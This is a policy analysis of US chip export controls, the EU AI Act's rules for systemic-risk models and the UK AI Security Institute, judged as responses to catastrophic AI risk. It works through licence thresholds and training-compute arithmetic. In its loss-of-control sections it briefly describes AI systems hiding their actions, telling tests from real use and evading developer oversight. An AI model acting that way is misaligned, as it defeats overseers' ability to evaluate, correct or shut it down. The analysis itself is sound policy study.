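# How US chip export controls, the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules and the UK AI Security Institute respond to catastrophic AI risk

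## The three policies and the question of motive

Since 2022 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each adopted a policy aimed at the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States restricts exports of the chips used to train them. The European Union places duties on the companies that make the most capable models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, tests such models for dangerous abilities. Commentators often describe all three policies as responses to the risk that AI could cause mass harm. That description may fit some of them better than others, because each policy also helps a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, sell technology or win credit at home.

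### Catastrophic risk and its routes

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable large-scale harm, either because people misuse it or because a system escapes human control. Governments have not agreed on how many deaths make a catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. Fifty people is a low threshold compared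 with the toll of a pandemic, and the routes to harm are the more useful part of the definition. They are close to those that governments listed after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England: misuse, cybersecurity and control.

The worry about weapons is that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that the Bletchley summit commissioned, cites a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. One trial found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help, beyond what the internet offers, on harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps in acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier trials, which had small samples and used weaker models, found little or no effect. Attackers would still need equipment, regulated materials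 and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much those barriers would hinder them.

Cyberattacks become catastrophic when they hit systems such as power or water on a large scale. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out entirely on its own. That finding quickly became dated. By November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) listed AI agents hacking governments among the year's dominant headlines.

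Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for it. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it does and planning over long periods. It would also need a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. The review judged that systems at the end of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones. It also judged that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less trustworthy. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others consider loss of control implausible, because they expect that the abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem first.

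In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models, so it overlaps heavily with catastrophic risk. The international review, however, uses the term for the slower effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Like nearly all current AI, it is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, until the network performs well. The result is a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. A developer who publishes the weights, creating an "open-weight" model,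 cannot take them back.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of passes through the data. Lawmakers use it as a proxy for a model's capability because general performance has tended to improve predictably with more compute. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's law sets its threshold at 10^26.

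A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second without stopping would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would need less than twelve days. Real clusters waste some of their capacity, so they take longer. Training a frontier model therefore requires a building full of specialised hardware and a great deal of electricity.

Governments focus on compute largely because it is easier to control than the other technical ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which people can copy and send anywhere. Large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and officials can count chips and operations. A handful of companies also dominate several steps in making the chips, so a government with influence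 over those companies can affect supply across the world.

These properties make chips equally convenient to restrict whether a government fears engineered pandemics or a rival's air force. Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms and hardware make a given ability cheaper over time, and that some narrow models may be dangerous while needing little compute. A policy based on compute can therefore miss some of the danger it is meant to address.

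### Who runs each policy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. The first set dates from 7 October 2022, according to the National Law Review. The controls are binding law and reach companies outside the United States that re-export or transfer the chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends licensing to chips bound for foreign data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing power to Chinese companies, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

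The EU's rules form part of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies supplying AI in the European market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, and providers of the most capable models have extra duties. Much of the Act concerns other issues, and the Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates the need for rules with the example of someone who may have been unfairly disadvantaged in a hiring decision and cannot find out why the AI system made that decision.

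AISI is a British government body, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, but it cannot impose binding rules on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

### Prevention, rivalry and advantage

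The most flattering explanation for these policies is that officials thought AI might contribute to mass death and acted to make that less likely. If so, the export controls are meant to keep the means of building dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, the EU rules are meant to make developers look for dangers and reduce them, and AISI's tests are meant to find dangerous abilities before the public gets access.

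Another possible motive is rivalry, with officials wanting their own state to keep a military or technological lead. This explanation fits the chip controls best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the 2022 rules, ties the controls to China's military modernisation, and the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the chip ban as an attempt to keep an edge over China. Both accounts make sense even if officials were worried only about ordinary military improvement, not a pandemic or a runaway system. Rivalry explains the European duties less well, because they fall on American and European companies as well as Chinese ones.

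Economic or political advantage is another possible motive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pairs the announcement of its November 2026 rule with a commitment to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. The Commission presents the AI Act as a way for Europe to lead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report a UK government estimate that AI assurance, the business of checking and certifying AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to the country by 2030, and they want AISI to help build that industry. Because this is their proposal for the institute's future, it is weak evidence about why ministers founded it. According to the Associated Press, the November rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The scandal could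 have affected when the rule was issued without being the reason for it.

These explanations can all be true of one policy. A control that stops a hostile state from using an American model to design a pathogen is both an act of rivalry, because it denies an adversary a weapon, and catastrophe prevention, because the weapon could kill millions. The AI Diffusion Rule mixed purposes similarly. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule as meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

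Preventing an American company from losing control of its own model in its own data centre is not part of rivalry with China. A government that cared only about that rivalry would have little reason to inspect the company's safety work, and might prefer to let it move faster. The difference between the two motives is therefore clearest in how a government treats the risk of accidents at home and at friendly companies.

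They can even conflict. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, careless organisations and AI systems that escape control. It includes races because competition could rush armies and companies into handing decisions to machines. Someone who thinks the worst danger is an adversary with a powerful system will reply that winning the race is how to prevent catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. Even if a state built one first and it did what its makers intended, some group could still seize it and use it for domination, at once or years later after institutions had changed. Winning would remove only one danger among several, and racing would make the adversary more likely to race too.

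The argument is strong against the idea that a lead is enough to ensure safety. It is weaker against chip controls themselves, because denying hardware to a rival might slow the rival without speeding anyone else up, depending on how the rival responds.

### A counterfactual test

A government may not have a single motive for a policy. BIS issued the November 2026 rule, but the bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Officials on the same side of such a dispute may also have different reasons.

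An easier question to answer is whether the policy would exist in its current form without fear of catastrophe, if everything else stayed the same, including competition with China, the interests of industry and the public's ordinary complaints about AI.

The words "in this shape" matter because Europe and Britain might have adopted some version of their policies without the fear of catastrophe. Europe might well have passed an AI Act anyway, since bias in hiring was reason enough for some law, but it is unclear whether that law would have included special duties for the most capable models. Britain might also have founded a public AI laboratory, but perhaps one that tested models for translation quality instead of their ability to help with pathogens.

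The test can show only whether fear of a catastrophe made a difference to a policy, not whether officials felt that fear. If rivalry alone was enough to produce the chip controls, they would exist without the fear, even if every official involved was worried about bioweapons. The test also doesn't measure whether a policy works. A rule that officials adopted to hold back China's army could still make a catastrophe less likely, and a sincere safety measure could fail.

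Some kinds of evidence about motive are stronger than others. Legal texts help because rivalry is a poor explanation for a rule that covers accidents at friendly companies, but a good one for a rule that depends on the buyer's nationality. They can't show what their drafters would have written in a less tense world. Official statements are weaker evidence, since a minister can give whichever reason the audience wants to hear, but they do show which reasons were being given and when. The drafting record is better evidence of causes because it can show that a clause was added after a particular warning or a particular company's lobbying, though much bargaining is never written down.

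When safety conflicts with other goals, a government's decisions are better evidence of its motives than its statements. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows a reason to grant it. A desire to promote trade easily explains the change. A desire to prevent catastrophe or to compete with China explains it only if officials believed that those particular chips, or the conditions on selling them, were safe enough.

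How a government uses its powers can show that a policy exists mainly on paper or depends on someone else's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned after 17 days. The episode suggests that the institute's access depends on US permission, but it reveals almost nothing about why Britain created the institute in 2023.

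Theoretical arguments provide indirect evidence about motive. A government that feared losing control of AI would presumably choose a policy with some chance of preventing it. Showing that a policy could not work is therefore evidence against prevention as the motive, but only weak evidence, since officials make mistakes. Measured effects are evidence about results but hardly about motive. If the danger falls after a policy takes effect, that does not establish that anyone adopted the policy for that purpose, or even that the policy caused the fall.

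## What the US chip rules control

The Bureau of Industry and Security has rewritten the chip controls several times since October 2022, but its basic tool is still a licence, which a seller must get before certain chips go to certain places or owners. The triggers for this requirement matter a great deal, because officials have no reason to look at a sale or an AI model that doesn't meet them.

### How a licence requirement works

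A company that wants to sell a chip abroad first looks up its classification number in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer, the buyer's parent company and the intended use. If it needs one and no exception covers it, the company applies to BIS and waits for a decision.

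A licence requirement therefore still allows the exports that BIS approves. How much trade it stops depends on the review policy that BIS publishes with it. Most applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval and refusal under a presumption of denial. Officials have the most discretion under case-by-case review, which has no presumption either way.

The licence requirement still applies after a chip's first sale. A foreign buyer may need a separate licence to resell the chip to another country, which counts as a re-export, or to transfer it to another company in the same country. The rules also cover chips that never pass through the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", explained in Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, US law can cover an item made entirely abroad with no American parts if its design, the design software or the factory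 equipment came from US technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so controls limited to exports from the United States would miss most of the supply.

The rules are strictest for Macau and for "Country Group D:5", the places under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since 2023 the rules have also covered companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by buying through a German subsidiary.

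### Measuring a chip: October 2022 and October 2023

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), it also limited what Americans could do to support such work anywhere in the world, even on products that US export rules did not otherwise cover.

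In 2022, a chip counted as advanced only if it calculated fast enough to meet a set threshold and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A manufacturer could therefore slow a chip's connections without reducing its calculating speed, and sell it in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS kept the old threshold for calculating speed and added a second test, based on calculating speed per square millimetre.

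BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the score is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a company can't change a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

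Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip belongs to the more tightly controlled tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The second condition is meant to stop buyers from getting round the first by, in BIS's words, "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If an H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each would still have the original's density of about 19, and so would need a licence.

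A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this tier a "gray zone", in which the seller must notify BIS before shipping and may later face a licence requirement.

Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers after the 2023 rule, and appears to have designed it to stay just within these limits. Nvidia rated the chip at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 line. If it has the same area as the H100, its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which TPP doesn't count. Memory speed matters because a chip running a finished model, as opposed to training one, often spends much of its time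 waiting for data from memory.

The 2023 rule also extended licence requirements for advanced chips to cover more than forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. It set a presumption of approval for applications for most of the newly added countries, and a presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries.

Two further rules closed gaps in the supply chain. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. In January 2025 it added a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) presents this rule as a way to help foundries comply. A foundry must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has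 approved or authorised status, or the foundry can show otherwise. Without a presumption like this, a Chinese company barred from buying an American chip could design its own and order it from a factory abroad.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the weights of models

These rules all targeted particular countries or their companies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would instead have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for sales that BIS considered safe.

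Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the exemptions. Companies could export chips without a licence to 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Many other countries had a national cap, below which licence applications had a presumption of approval. Any single recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres across most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

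The rule also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain models. The chip controls had previously covered only hardware and the technology for making it. Sending the weights of a covered model abroad would have needed a licence, as would sending weights trained abroad on chips made with US technology. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control excluded models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and open-weight models of any size.

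The second of those limits matters a great deal for the risk of misuse. The control could have helped keep a secret American model from a rival government, because a developer would have needed permission to send private weights to a data centre in a country outside the exceptions. But the developer could have published the same weights without permission, and anyone in the world could then have downloaded them and stripped out their safeguards.

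The Diffusion Rule did contain one provision about training inside the United States. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes a warning sign that BIS gave American cloud companies, which covered training an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights. Even this provision depended on the customer's foreign ownership, so it would not have applied to an American-owned customer ordering the same model.

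Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

### January 2026: H200-class chips for China

The next change, which took effect on 15 January 2026, loosened the controls by moving certain chips bound for China and Macau to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

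The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, which is about three quarters of the new ceiling. Nvidia gives its memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes a second, also well within the limit. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half of one per cent below the ceiling. Nvidia's later B200, at about 36,000, is far above it. The H200 and MI325X, which the rule names as examples, both have more than three times the 2023 TPP threshold of 4,800. Exporters still need a licence for them, but no longer face a presumption of refusal.

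For case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to make a long list of certifications, with those on American supply near the top. The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The total processing performance (TPP) of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the chips the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If a company had shipped 100,000 H200s to those customers, it could apply to send 50,000 to China, with a combined TPP of nearly 800 million.

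Other certifications concern the buyer. The chips may not be for a military or military-intelligence user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must screen its own customers and describe its physical security, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must also promise not to give anyone not named in the application model weights trained on the chips, unless BIS agrees.

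Finally, an independent laboratory based in the United States must test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before export. It checks their speed, memory and connections against the licence application. It doesn't test what a model can do, which is what "third-party testing" usually means in discussions of AI safety, and there may not be a model at that stage.

The testing requirement also affects the route the chips take. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so a seller shipping directly from another country still faces a presumption of denial (Baker McKenzie, 2026). On the same day, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips passing through the United States on their way to foreign customers.

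### November 2026: renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres outside China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers as data centres there began to serve the Chinese market. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals mainly with this trade.

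Its central provision, section 744.24, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies from the arms-embargo group or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share workloads over a network, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting work between sites. BIS reviews applications case by case.

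Sellers need a licence only if they know about the restricted use, but BIS defines knowledge broadly. A seller must be able to show how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. If a data centre had no Chinese customers at delivery but later takes on a large one, that change of use counts as a transfer and needs authorisation. Operators that already served such customers at this scale had 90 days to get a licence.

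The rule also covers middlemen. According to Holland & Knight, a licence may be needed if a data centre's customer is, for example, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as the National Law Review explains, chips there have never left the country, so there is no export to license. This rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia that it may not rent in Malaysia.

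BIS did not translate its threshold into numbers of chips. The figures below use the approximate TPP that the National Law Review gives for each chip.

| Chip | TPP | Below the January 2026 speed ceiling of 21,000? | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | Yes | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | No | 334 |
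| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | No | 223 |

A customer with 758 H100s could perform 10^25 training operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in about 386 days. This estimate is calculated here and does not come from the rule. It assumes that the customer trains with 16-bit numbers and that the chips run without stopping at 40% of their peak, to allow for the capacity that real clusters waste. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives a peak of 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17, and 40% of that is 3 × 10^17. Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would take half as long. Reaching 10^26 operations at 16 bits would take more than ten years.

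So the threshold is low for a company that wants to compete at the frontier, but not especially low for one that would accept a model a few years behind. A Chinese customer could rent slightly less than 12 million TPP and, in about thirteen months, train a model that crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold, without needing a licence under this provision.

It would also have to avoid a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" in an embargoed country. BIS says this control already applies where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS holds that the control has always meant this, and tells companies that broke it to report themselves. That reading is open to dispute. WilmerHale recalls that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations at all, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS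 also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The bill had passed the House of Representatives but was not yet law when the rule came out. A court could therefore cut back the part of the rule on renting.

The second, simpler part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement, as long as their suppliers file monthly reports. Those reports identify the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exemption doesn't extend to the remote-access provision, so an American operator in Malaysia still needs authorisation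 to serve a large Chinese customer.

### What the November rule removed and exempted

The November rule replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing with these narrower controls and deleted the classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, so the controls lost were those on models. Since BIS never enforced the weights control, its removal changed little in practice. But an American developer can now expect to send the weights of its best model to a foreign data centre without a licence requirement written for such weights. The January 2026 rule includes a promise about weights, but only as a condition on sales of particular chips to China.

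Removing the control on model weights fits poorly with the view that the chip rules are a defence against catastrophe. Once a dangerous model exists, a thief or a hostile government would want its weights most, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government worried about this might have kept the control and extended it. But a licence requirement only restrains people who apply for licences, and it would not have stopped a theft. The removal is therefore better evidence that officials saw little value in this control than that they had no fear of powerful models.

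The rule's main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content for users of services such as online shops and social media. A data centre may provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP solely for this purpose if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, software or other new content. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict its legal text, because the introduction says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

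The exemption for commercial recommender systems is one of the few places where the November rule distinguishes between kinds of AI. It makes sense if BIS was worried about catastrophe, since a recommender system is unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen, but it makes equal sense if BIS was worried about China's army or wanted to spare ordinary commerce. BIS now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", but the rule defines commercial recommender systems as "SI tools", so the phrase does not refer to a machine that could outwit its makers.

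### The rules and the routes to catastrophe

The chip rules address the risk of CBRN weapons by forbidding sales for use in such weapons and by making it harder for embargoed states to train models that might help design them. Both measures could matter if the attacker is a government or a large company in China, Russia or North Korea. The rules do nothing about an attacker who uses an American chatbot, or who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a modest number of chips, because that attacker buys nothing that needs a licence. Officials applying the rules also don't check whether the model would give useful answers.

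Cyberattackers who run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once need a lot of computing power for as long as the attack lasts. The November threshold applies to computing power whether the customer uses it to train a model or run one, so it could limit the scale of an attack by a covered company that depends on rented chips. But an American model could break into a power company's network from an American data centre without any chips being exported.

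The US chip rules do least to address loss of control. An American company can train a model of any size in the US without a chip export licence. The rules don't require it to tell BIS about the training, test whether the model deceives its overseers, or show that it can shut the model down. They are nearly as permissive for companies in friendly countries. Katten advises that European data centres may keep buying American chips to serve ordinary customers, and none of the checks it describes covers how those customers' models behave. Having fewer chips might delay a Chinese laboratory from losing control of a system, but the rules apply to Chinese laboratories in the same way however careful they are.

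The licence requirement always depends on where the chip is going and who owns the company that will use it, and sometimes on what the company will use it for. The rules therefore don't address accidents in the United States, even though the companies training the most powerful models are largely American. Domestic accidents are where the aims of rivalry and prevention differ most clearly. Still, the rules are consistent with a government that fears catastrophe but believes the danger lies mainly in embargoed countries.

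### The reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required its own developers to report to the government if they were building the most powerful AI models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

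A company above the threshold had to tell the government its training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The order defined the models of concern as those that could make it much easier for non-experts to create CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. These are the same three routes to catastrophe, and the definition applied regardless of the nationality of the model's owner.

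On the same assumptions as before, a cluster at the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP would reach the lower biological threshold of 10^23 operations in less than four days. A cluster a tenth of that size would take about 39 days. The chip rules set no such lower limit for work on pathogens, so a customer could train a narrow biological model while staying well below the licensing threshold.

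The order also required companies to report very large computing clusters anywhere in the United States, whoever owned them. The threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. That is more than 130 times the computing power a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies before a licence is required.

The order's reporting duty was weak because developers did not have to pass the tests they reported, or wait for permission before training or releasing a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. Both measures used a threshold of 10^26 operations, the order for reports on domestic models and the rule for exports of closed weights. Companies never had to comply with both at once, because the reporting duty ended almost four months before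 they would have had to comply with the control on weights.

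## What the EU rules require of the most capable models

The American reporting duty ended in January 2025, and a broader one under the AI Act began to apply in the European Union that August. A company that supplies the EU with one of the most capable general-purpose models must now tell the European Commission about the model, test it, reduce any dangers the company finds and report serious incidents. The duties apply wherever the company is based.

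### How a model enters the category

Under the Act, a general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's working test is whether a model can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The strictest duties apply only to a smaller group, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Commission's *Article 3* page contains the two definitions on which that phrase depends.

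The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. Unlike California's law, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for a harm to count.

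The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. If every model on the market were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities. A model that could help a terrorist with a pathogen in 2026 might lose the label once newer models overtook it, even though it could still give the same help.

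The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out the Act's two routes into the category. A model qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission must change that threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It is still 10^25 in the text as amended to 27 July 2026, so for now an older model above the threshold is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities even after better models appear.

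A developer can estimate the figure with a common rule of thumb: six operations for each weight and each token of training data, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six come from running the token forward through the network, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. The other four come from working backwards to find out how each weight should change. Suppose a developer trains a model with 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens:

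6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 operations, which the training would cross after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on the same data, would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold. Under the assumptions used earlier, the cluster of 12 million TPP that a foreign data centre may offer Chinese customers without an American licence would take about four years to train the larger model.

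According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. In this example, the developer could do this calculation before training starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the Act's rationale that companies have to plan training and allocate computing power well in advance. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training, as the US government could under the 2023 order, but the EU threshold is ten times lower.

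When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company must prove this, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require the argument to be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer might be able to make this argument if an expensive training run produced a less capable model than expected.

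The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission's examples of these criteria are evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The number of users is a much better guide to how far biased or false output would spread than to whether a model could help build a weapon. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

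These rules probably don't cover a model that only handles DNA, however useful it might be for designing a pathogen, because it isn't general enough. They also have no counterpart to the American order's lower threshold for biological models.

### The four duties

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of the most capable models four duties beyond the paperwork required of every provider of general-purpose models. The unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the text as *Article 55*.

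The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial, or "red-team", testing. It must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks "at Union level" from the model's development, release or use. It must document any serious incident and report it to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The model and its physical infrastructure must also have adequate cybersecurity, which in practice means protecting the weights from theft.

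Words such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" leave a great deal open. Article 55 doesn't name any weapon or mention loss of control, set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model, or require the company to wait for official approval. Companies can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until European standards replace it. Those that follow neither must show the Commission that they have an adequate alternative.

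### The Code of Practice

The Code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, appeared on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs give OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models they had in mind. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, though under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof.

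The chapter fills in what Article 55 leaves open. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that a signatory must always assess:

- **CBRN:** the model makes it much easier for attackers to acquire or use such weapons, makes their attacks much worse, or contributes to an accident.
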